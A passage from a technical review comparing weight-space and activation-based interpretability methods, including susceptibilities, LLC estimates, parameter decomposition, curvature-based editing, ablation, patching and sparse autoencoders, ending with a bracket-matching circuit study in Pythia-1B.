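The inner covariance measures how much the model's errors are concentrated in states with strong collisions. A negative susceptibility means that when a change in the component's weights raises the average error, the errors also tend to become more concentrated in those states.

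When the draws varied only the weights of all the attention heads together, the susceptibility was positive early in training and became negative just as the model's error on colliding particles started to fall quickly. The susceptibility stayed flat when the draws varied all the model's weights.

The timing fits the expected role of the heads, and the researchers could measure the error on collisions independently. But they compared the heads with the whole model, not with the MLP layers alone, so the sign change may not be specific to the heads. They also treated all 32 heads as one component, so the experiment doesn't show which heads handle collisions or how they calculate the result. The researchers chose the sampler settings by checking that the chains were stable, and did not systematically test whether other settings would give the same result.

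In a second experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to generate 16×16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They varied the probability $h$ that a square is occupied and measured the response of the whole model. The behaviour of the ordinary susceptibility had little to do with paths. It was negative for low $h$ and positive for high $h$, and it shrank towards zero as the model became accurate across the whole range of $h$.

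They then counted only the prediction errors at critical squares, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible given the squares the model has already seen. The resulting susceptibility was positive at every $h$ and largest when $h$ was low, which suggested that sparse grids are more useful for learning about paths. Models trained on more of these grids did learn to form paths faster. Changing which prediction errors are counted can therefore change what a susceptibility measures, even with the same weights and the same shift in the data.

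### Clusters in Pythia-14M

PCA on a handful of heads can find only a few patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* looks for many more in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, for a total of 780,000 tokens in context. They estimated the susceptibilities of 32 components to each token and grouped the tokens that produced similar responses.

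After standardizing the values and subtracting each token's average over the components, they linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving higher weights to links between tokens with more similar responses. A good cluster has many links inside it and few to the outside, so its conductance is low. If the links of a cluster's members have a total weight of 100, and 20 of that leads outside, the conductance is 0.2.

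The algorithm starts from a random token and simulates a walk along the links, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks the other tokens by how often the walk visits them, then cuts the list where the conductance is lowest. If the resulting group includes almost every token the walk reached, the starting point was probably in the middle of a large, even mass of points, so the algorithm discards those tokens and tries again elsewhere. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens, and stops when it has dealt with 99.9% of the data.

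This procedure found 510 clusters. With an average size of 976, they contain about 64% of the tokens, assuming that the clusters do not overlap. Some examples are:

- names of variables that follow a multiplication sign;
- months and seasons;
- the answers "True" and "False" in mathematics problems;
- opening brackets before the options in a multiple-choice question;
- the names of closing HTML tags.

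The clusters sometimes separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are mostly in separate clusters. Other clusters contain different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also read 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

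Many clusters are simpler than these examples suggest. Their final tokens have an average entropy (a measure of variety) of 1.23, equivalent to between two and four equally common tokens, depending on the units. Many clusters also come from the mathematics problems, which a program generated from a few templates.

The components respond differently to two uses of a bracket that fall in different clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* suggests that the two uses involve "different computational mechanisms", but the same heads might handle both in different proportions. The clusters do not identify which heads are involved, because they combine the responses of all 32 components.

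The researchers also measured the conductance of these clusters using responses from larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Random sets are a weak baseline, since identical tokens would probably also have similar responses. When the researchers ran the algorithm directly on the larger models, it found 241 to 358 clusters in most of them, and fewer than in Pythia-14M in all of them. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances become noisier with more components.

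### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

If the clusters reflect the model's internal structure, an independent method should find some of the same patterns. The researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

They examined up to 30 examples from each cluster, comparing a feature's activation at the chosen token with its activation at the other tokens in a window of about 60. The feature counted as active if its activation at the chosen token was in the top tenth for the window and at least 0.1. It matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature.

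Chance cannot explain these matches, because a feature that reached the top tenth at random would do so in about three of 30 examples, not 24. Most of the matched features were also active in fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters, although the detailed matching rule does not require this. For example, the feature for "True" and "False" answers was active in 90% of its cluster's examples and 0.2% of the others.

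A match may still mean only that the feature and the cluster respond to the same token. A feature for any opening bracket would match a cluster of brackets after function names, and would rarely be active in randomly chosen clusters because few contain brackets. The published list shows signs of this, with one feature matching three different clusters of the word "and" and another matching both four-space and eight-space indentation. A stronger test would check whether the features also separate the two uses of an asterisk, or compare the 50.8% with the match rate for groups formed from token identity alone. *Towards Spectroscopy* warns against reading too much into the rate, and presents it as evidence that the methods are consistent with each other.

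### Replacing posterior draws with Gaussian noise

The clusters might not depend on the loss landscape at all, if adding random noise to the weights gave the same ones. The researchers tested this by setting $n\beta$ to 0, so that only the localization term determined the draws. The same tokens and components then gave the following results:

| | Posterior draws | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
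| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of the final tokens | 1.23 | 0.94 |

With Gaussian noise instead of posterior draws, the components' responses were more alike, and the clusters were smaller and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. Closing HTML tags still had a cluster, but opening ones did not. The share of tokens in clusters fell more sharply than the number of clusters. Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 21% of the tokens for the 288 clusters found with Gaussian noise, compared with 64% for those found with posterior draws.

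This is good evidence that the loss term improves the measurement. But noise alone still gave 288 clusters, so some of the structure does not require sampling from a posterior. The comparison was also uneven, because without the loss term the weights can move much further in steep directions, which should damage the model's predictions more. Narrower noise, chosen to raise the average loss by the same amount as the posterior draws, might have done better. The sampler also adapts its step sizes to the gradients. If it multiplies the gradients by $n\beta$ first, setting $n\beta$ to 0 turned off this adaptation too.

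The test used noise of the same size in every direction, so it doesn't show which part of the loss landscape matters. Gaussian noise that is smaller in steep directions and larger in flat ones would reflect only the curvature. If such noise recovered all 510 clusters, the curvature would be enough to explain them.

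## Experiments that use curvature without sampling

One can calculate slopes and curvature directly from gradients at the trained weights instead of inferring them from posterior samples. This avoids the risk that a sampling chain will drift away from the model or stop too early. The experimenter also doesn't have to choose a component first, because the calculation can find directions that use part of a head or span several heads.

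### Flat directions as clutter

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed that flat directions are a large part of why networks are hard to interpret. If some weights can change without affecting what the network computes, their values are partly arbitrary. Rewriting the network in a form that does not depend on these arbitrary values should make the real interactions easier to see.

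To measure flatness, they use the mean squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. Like Ji and colleagues' KL loss, this is zero at the trained weights even if training has not finished. They also stop short of the limit in the definition of the LLC, and compute the exponent at a chosen extra loss $\varepsilon$:

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon)$$

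For the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c = 0.1$, the two terms are equal at $w = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.0002. The exponent is close to 1/4 well above that loss and close to 1/2 well below it. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to choose $\varepsilon$, which is much the same problem as choosing $n\beta$.

They identify three sources of flat directions. If the activations entering a weight matrix are always zero along some direction, the weights that read that direction can take any value. Weights that write to a direction later layers don't use are also free, at least as far as curvature can measure. The third source is units that always switch on and off together. The equivalent for attention is two heads in the same layer that always attend to the same positions. Only the sum of their outputs matters, so one can move weights from one head to the other without changing the model's output.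 The result of ablating one of these heads would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how the weights are split between them.

They also argue that networks made of separate modules should have more flat directions, because the flat directions in one module cannot interfere with those in another. If training favours flat solutions, it should favour modular ones. The argument is heuristic and does not count flat directions among the weights that connect the modules.

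### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested the idea by describing each layer's activations in new coordinates. They first applied PCA, discarded directions in which the activations hardly varied, and rescaled the rest to equal variance. They then calculated how strongly each remaining direction affected the next layer, rotated to the singular vectors of the resulting matrix, and discarded directions with no effect. They used ordinary PCA as the baseline.

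The results on small networks were mixed to good. In the middle layer of five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the researchers found about 14 irrelevant directions with PCA and three with the new basis. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. Its directions were no more consistently tied to a single step of the known algorithm than PCA's were.

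In simple image classifiers, the new basis always needed fewer connections. It also isolated one direction per layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles. As a classifier, the final layer's direction scored 0.932 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.946 for the whole network. Replacing its value with the average for the image's true category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the direction affects the animal–vehicle decision, but it is weaker evidence that the direction does nothing else, because the replacement also gives the network information about the right answer.

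The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others had no clear meaning. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. The advantage was more consistent in the much smaller TinyStories-1M, but the researchers found no evidence of modules in either model.

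They suspect that the basis had too few directions. A basis for a 768-dimensional layer has at most 768 directions, but a language model may represent many more features with overlapping directions. The result is therefore evidence against this particular basis, and weaker evidence on whether removing flat directions could help in some other form.

### Slopes for individual inputs

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, allow for overlapping parts by keeping the inputs separate. They look for directions in weight space, which they call subnetworks, that each matter for only some inputs. Their method uses first derivatives, so it captures the linear effects that susceptibilities miss.

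An output's distance from itself has no slope at the trained weights. They therefore compare the output on each input $x_i$ with the output on another, randomly chosen input $x_r$, and calculate the gradient

$$g_i = \nabla_w D\bigl(f(x_i, w),\ f(x_r, w^*)\bigr)\Big|_{w=w^*}$$

where $D$ is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. An encoder converts each gradient into a strength for every subnetwork. The method keeps the largest 10% of strengths in the batch and uses a decoder to rebuild the gradients from them. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error, measured relative to the size of the gradients. The subnetworks can overlap, unlike the directions from PCA.

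Chrisman and colleagues tested this on four toy networks whose tasks suggest what the parts should be.

| Task | Expected parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 inputs using 2 hidden units | 5 | One subnetwork per input, 19% error |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs using 5 hidden units | 10 | One subnetwork per input, 6.4% error |
| Compute weighted sums of 30 inputs that are active in groups of 5 | 6 | One subnetwork per group |
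| Square 5 inputs using 4 hidden layers | 5 | One subnetwork per input, 32% error |

In the second network, the coefficients recovered from the subnetworks accounted for 92% of the variation in the true coefficients. The high error in the last network comes partly from the 10% rule, which allows an average of only half a subnetwork per input when there are five subnetworks. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed its associated output, but large enough moves also changed other outputs.

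The method succeeded in recovering overlapping parts, but the researchers knew roughly how many to look for, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. When they allowed only three subnetworks for the five squares, the method found three of the five parts. With 10 or 15 subnetworks, it still found parts specific to one input, along with a few unused ones.

They also split one attention block of an eight-million-parameter story model into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction error was 40%, but many subnetworks seemed to have recognisable roles. One affected the word after "Thank", and another the name after "Lily and". The researchers identified these roles by reading the most affected examples, and describe the results as preliminary and mostly qualitative.

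### What low-curvature weights store

Another way to split the weights is by curvature averaged over a large dataset. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to separate memorised text from more general abilities in the MLP layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

The full Fisher information matrix is far too large to compute for such a model. Even a single 768×3,072 weight matrix has 2.4 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC, a standard approximation, replaces the Fisher matrix with two smaller matrices, which have about 10 million entries in total for this example. $A$ describes how the activations entering the weight matrix vary together, and $G$ describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

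If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $g_i$, then the direction $u_i v_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $g_i a_j$. The weight matrix is a sum of such directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Merullo and colleagues rank the directions by curvature, keep enough of the top ones to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero. In the main experiment, they keep 60% of the curvature in two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

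The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% after it. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The damage to other abilities depended on the kind of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
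| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rare facts more than common ones, and accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The researchers cannot tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or uses precise calculations that few other inputs need.

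These results count against the idea that flat directions are unused. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one input in 10,000 and none for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every input. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the first looks almost flat even though the model relies on it for those inputs. The first direction would also add little to an LLC estimate. At the settings Wang and colleagues used for single heads, it would add less than 0.001, while the second would add about 0.07. Rarely used directions would have much effect on a head's estimate only if there were a great many of them.

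K-FAC probably exaggerates this contrast, because it assumes that activations and gradients vary independently. If a direction's activation and gradient are both 1 on the same 1% of inputs and zero otherwise, the true average curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.01 and gets 0.0001. A direction used on every input has no such error. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, and Merullo and colleagues warn that its smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable.

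The paper also tested a method that does not use curvature, removing the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no gradients. In the seven-billion-parameter model this worked almost as well, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly less damage to predictions on ordinary text. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations remained after the curvature-based removal, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value removal.

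The image classifiers gave better evidence. Merullo and colleagues trained one with random labels on 10% of its images, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Each edit reduced the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the correct label for 66.5% of the randomly labelled images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the other edit. The curvature edit also raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

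Low curvature also doesn't reliably indicate how little the loss will rise when a direction is removed. For a parabola, setting the coefficient $C_{ij}$ to zero raises the loss by $\frac12 g_i a_j C_{ij}^2$, which depends on the coefficient as well as the curvature. The language-model edit discarded 40% of the estimated curvature in the matrices it changed and raised the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18. The edit therefore removed weights that the model was using, including some used outside recitation.

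### Parts that can be removed in any combination

Neither slopes nor second derivatives can detect the pair of backups described earlier, in which each part can replace the other. Both parts look flat, so a method that discarded every flat direction would remove both and change the output. Parameter decomposition avoids this by testing large changes to the weights. It splits a network's weights into a sum of parts and requires that, on each input, the unneeded parts can be removed without changing the output.

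*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early version of parameter decomposition, makes the connection with degeneracy explicit. A part of the network that can be removed on some inputs is a flat direction of the loss on those inputs. The data-refined LLC measures flatness on a dataset the experimenter has chosen, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to find which inputs go with which flat directions.

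*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part is a direction in one weight matrix, with the same $u v^\top$ form that Merullo and colleagues used. For each token, a second network gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1, so a part with $g = 0$ can be present, absent or anything in between. It trains the decomposition so that the predictions stay close to the original model's for any permitted choice of these numbers. In the backup example, marking both parts as unnecessary would break this rule, because the permitted choices include removing both.

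Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers test random ones and ones optimised to do the most damage. The loss therefore has to stay low across a region around the trained weights, which is a stronger condition than zero curvature at one point. Further training terms favour parts that are rarely needed and a decomposition that uses few parts at a time.

The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, of which a typical token needed 205. With random choices for the unneeded parts, the loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model, which had reached 2.84 after only 27% of its training compute. When the choices were optimised to do damage, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so the region contains settings that destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition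 would not need to withstand every such attack, but it is unclear how much failure is acceptable.

### Functions that cross heads

The attention layers give the most direct evidence against treating a head as a unit. The model has an ordinary previous-token head in its second layer, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. The decomposition yielded one part in the query weights and one in the key weights that together produce this behaviour. Both parts are largest in the previous-token head but extend into other heads.

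The two parts extend into other heads, but this is weak evidence because the method lets every part cover all the heads in a layer, and nearly all of the query and key parts do. The interventions are more convincing. Of the query parts the researchers ablated, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between the two parts eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

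If this is typical, the weight-refined LLC and the susceptibility of the previous-token head each measure only that head's part of a function it shares with neighbouring heads, whose weights are held fixed. Sampling could in principle treat all the heads in a layer as one component, but this would not separate the functions they share.

These methods have no sampler settings, but they require other choices. Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to search for the best layers to edit, and Chrisman and colleagues chose the number and size of their language model's subnetworks somewhat arbitrarily. Parameter decomposition requires balancing five training terms. However, the number of parts it finds does not depend only on how many the experimenter allows. Runs with between half and four times the original number of available parts all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 active ones, at about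 the same accuracy.

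## Comparison with activation-based methods and a direct test in Pythia-1B

All the measurements described so far change a network's weights or calculate what would happen if they changed. Activation-based methods instead change the outputs those weights produce. Shifting a component's weights by $u$ gives exactly the same predictions as patching the resulting output into the original network at every token position. Ji and colleagues confirmed this in Pythia-1B with weight settings drawn from a localized posterior. The predictions were identical for an MLP layer, and for an attention head the log-probabilities differed by at most about 0.00002 because of rounding.

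The reverse does not hold, because most activation patches match no small weight change. A weight change applies the same shift $u$ on every input, while an experimenter can patch each input separately. One head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights. On 128 strings of 128 tokens, it produces 4.2 million numbers before its output matrix, so there are about twice as many values to patch as weights to adjust, and more text widens the gap. Zero ablation has the same effect as setting the head's output matrix to zero, but that change is as large as the weights themselves. Replacing the output at each position with its average over many texts generally matches no weight change of any size. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses a first-order approximation of the link between weight changes and activation changes to choose where to edit activations, and warns that the approximation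 may not hold for large changes.

If the two approaches disagree about a component, then, they must have made different changes to its output or summarised the effects differently.

### Choosing what to change

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron as a special case of patching a subspace, which is a set of directions in activation space. An experimenter can therefore test one signal in a head's output and leave the rest alone. Posterior sampling could in principle use any subset of the weights, but the experiments have mostly used whole heads and MLP layers.

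Ablation requires a replacement for the output it removes, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Ji and colleagues removed all eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct closing bracket to a wrong one. Replacing the heads' outputs with zero cut this preference by half, from 3.56 to 1.78. Replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the score for single-head ablation in GPT-2 small ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with averages. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that results also depend on the measure of damage and on the text the replacement comes from.

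*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the different replacements on one scale. For example, a neuron that helps a model judge whether a statement is true might have an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. Leaving it at 3 is a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint of 2 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. If the two activations had been 1 and −1, zero ablation would have been a dose of 0 and would only have removed the distinction between true and false.

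Weight-based measurements need no replacement value, which is an advantage. But they require choosing a temperature, a localization strength and units for the weights, and the Pythia-1B results depend heavily on the units.

### Signals that the network does not normally use

A patch can also change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an example from Makelov and colleagues. One direction, A, varies with a concept, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read a second direction, B, but it is normally constant. Suppose A is 1 on one input and −1 on another, while B is 0 on both. Patching from the second input to the first along the diagonal between A and B sets B to −1, a value it never normally takes. The answer may then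 change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network reads the concept from the patched direction.

Activation-based methods can also mislead when the edits are large. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation in particular can produce activations outside the normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. In the two cases studied, vectors 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change between the two kinds of input produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively, while vectors of natural size had very little effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same signal on its own.

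Small weight changes avoid the problem of size, but they can still affect the loss through routes the network doesn't normally use. By the patching identity, a random shift of a head's weights adds a signal to the head's output, often in a direction the head rarely writes to. If later layers are sensitive to that direction, the loss rises. The trace of the Fisher information sums these responses over all weight directions, so it partly measures the network's sensitivity to outputs the head never produces.

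### Backups and counterweights

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised network in which several parts each carry enough of a signal to flip a decision. Patching any one of them flips the decision, but ablating one doesn't, because the others still carry the signal. A researcher who used only one of these methods would conclude either that every part is important (from patching) or that none is (from ablation).

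Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on was already there before the ablation. They studied four instruction-tuned models on true-or-false questions, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Of 81 later directions these neurons could influence, 52 opposed the neurons' signal, roughly in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, this opposition weakens too, so the answer changes less than one would expect. The researchers chose the directions based on which words they promote or suppress, so the share may not hold for the rest of the network.

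Measuring the loss around one component at a time doesn't solve the problem of backups either, as the earlier example of two interchangeable parts showed. One can vary two components together, but Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs of components and an even greater number of larger groups.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn their own units instead of starting from attention heads. The main doubt is whether the model itself uses these units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mostly the most common features.

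The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which they fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to those values. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. This also makes the agreement between susceptibility clusters and autoencoder features weaker evidence for either method.

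If an experimenter edits a feature and replaces the activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, the network also loses everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original activation and adding only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction. Even then, a successful edit shows what the manipulation does, and they would want tests of alternative pathways before accepting it as an explanation of how the unmodified network works.

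### Cost and results

Ablating a component takes one evaluation of the chosen text. For their LLC estimates at the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ran four chains of 768 steps per component and evaluated all the text at every step, so each estimate took at least 3,000 evaluations. Sparse autoencoders take more compute at the start, but researchers can reuse them for many questions. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

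| Method | Unit | Main choices | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Any part of an activation | Replacement value, text, measure of damage | One evaluation of the text per unit | How much the predictions depend on the unit |
| Patching | Any part of an activation | Pairs of inputs, measure of change | One evaluation per unit and pair | Whether the unit can carry a difference between inputs |
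| Sparse autoencoder | Learned direction | Layer, dictionary size, sparsity | Training on hundreds of millions of tokens | Candidate features and the text that activates them |
| LLC estimate | Chosen weights | Temperature, localization, units, text | Often thousands of evaluations per unit | One number |
| Susceptibilities | Chosen weights | The same, and the tokens to test | Sampling, with every token evaluated at each draw | A response to each token |

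None of these results describes an algorithm. Autoencoder features and clusters of susceptibilities come closest, because one can read the text they respond to and guess what it has in common. To establish that a network carries out particular steps, researchers have to propose the steps and then intervene on the quantities each one is supposed to compute. Ji and colleagues did this for one task in Pythia-1B, so they could compare the loss geometry with a circuit found independently of it.

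### The bracket circuit

The researchers test the model on completing strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). The model reads the word "Brackets:" followed by a string with two or four types of bracket, and the researchers score it wherever the next token is a closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, called a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it closes. The correct closing bracket always matches the top of the stack. Every intermediate quantity in this algorithm has an exact value, so the researchers knew what to look for inside the model.

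Pythia-1B has only partly learned to match brackets. With four bracket types, its most probable next token was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal. If it had to choose among the four closing brackets, it would be right 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, the researchers set each component's output to zero in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a randomly chosen wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 components. Counting layers and heads from zero as before, the five stages are:

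| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | MLP 0 and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs 1 to 5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Read which type of bracket to close | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Convert the type into a closing bracket | MLP 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs 13 to 15 |

The best evidence for this account comes from removing single variables. The researchers fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that represents which places in the stack are full and the type of bracket in each. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The researchers also tested the three dimensions that distinguish the four closing brackets from one another. Removing these dimensions from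 the outputs of the 15 components that write to them lowered accuracy to 39.3%.

The account is incomplete. When the researchers limited the outputs of 24 components to the four kinds of information they had named, the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket, so about a quarter depends on something else. The boundary of the circuit is also somewhat arbitrary. With two bracket types, the search at the final checkpoint reached its 80% target with only 13 components. A longer list of heads that provide evidence for the correct closing bracket also includes seven that are not among the 26.

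The circuit also changed during training. On strings with two bracket types, removing head 7:4 did the most harm of the three layer-7 heads at step 1,000, and removing head 7:5 did the most at step 3,000. By step 32,000, removing either one improved the model's preference for the correct bracket, while head 7:2 still helped. Probes alone would have given a misleading picture of this development, because a linear probe could already read the nesting depth from layer 2 of the untrained network, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 (1 is perfect). The network did have to learn the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, for which the probe's $R^2$ rose from 0.03 to 0.68.

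### Keeping the predictions intact

Because ordinary SGLD chains drift too far from the trained weights in this model, Ji and colleagues set limits in advance on how much the model may change. A weight setting counts as local only if the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights. The limits on predictions must hold for closing brackets and for all positions, including when the weights move only half as far and a quarter as far.

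The researchers then shifted each component's weights in random directions and kept only the draws that were local. They measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints, using six checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 for the statistics. In a panel of 33 components, all 256 draws were local for 98.3% of component-checkpoint pairs when the displacement was 5% of the typical weight size, but for only 52% of pairs when it was 20%.

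In the local region, the loss was almost exactly a parabola. With displacements of 10%, the average loss differed from its parabolic approximation by about 0.65%. In a separate check, the quartic part of the loss typically contributed 0.03% of the LLC estimate at the lowest temperature tested. The estimate therefore measures almost nothing beyond the Fisher information. This simplified the rest of the study, because the researchers could calculate the Fisher eigenvalues and use the curvature formula to get the estimate at any temperature. But it also means that the study tests whether curvature tracks function, and provides little evidence about the degenerate directions that motivated the LLC.

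### Ranking the components after training

At the final checkpoint, the researchers ranked the 144 components by their LLC estimates and by the KL divergence that zero-ablating each one caused on the same brackets. The rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean they were identical. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP layers. The difference between the two kinds of component raises the overall figure, since an MLP layer has 16 times as many weights as a head.

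The estimates had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so the 0.64 is in effect a comparison between total curvature and ablation. At these settings, the eight layer-0 heads had an average estimate of 0.52, compared with a theoretical maximum of about one million for a head with 2.1 million weights. The temperature was too high for the estimate to count constrained directions.

On natural text that contains brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and for heads alone it was −0.18. This batch had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. Some of the mechanism carries over, because removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers removed just 1% of each component's output, so the size of the ablation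 doesn't explain why it is weak. The correlation is more likely weak because ablation moves the output in one direction, while the LLC estimate averages over all the directions in which the weights can move.

The correlation with ablation depended about as much on the units of the weights as on the text. When the researchers gave every weight displacements with the same absolute spread, instead of scaling them to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the synthetic brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the displacements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the units, but the two choices still lead to quite different conclusions.

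### Changes during training

A more demanding test asks whether a component's geometry changes when its role does. For each component, Ji and colleagues took the changes in a geometric quantity and in the ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints and converted both to ranks. They removed the part they could predict from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and correlated what was left. For quantities other than the Fisher trace, they also removed the part they could predict from the trace. The medians over components were:

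| Quantity | Own ablation effect, all 144 | Model-wide median effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | not reported | 0.02 | −0.09 |

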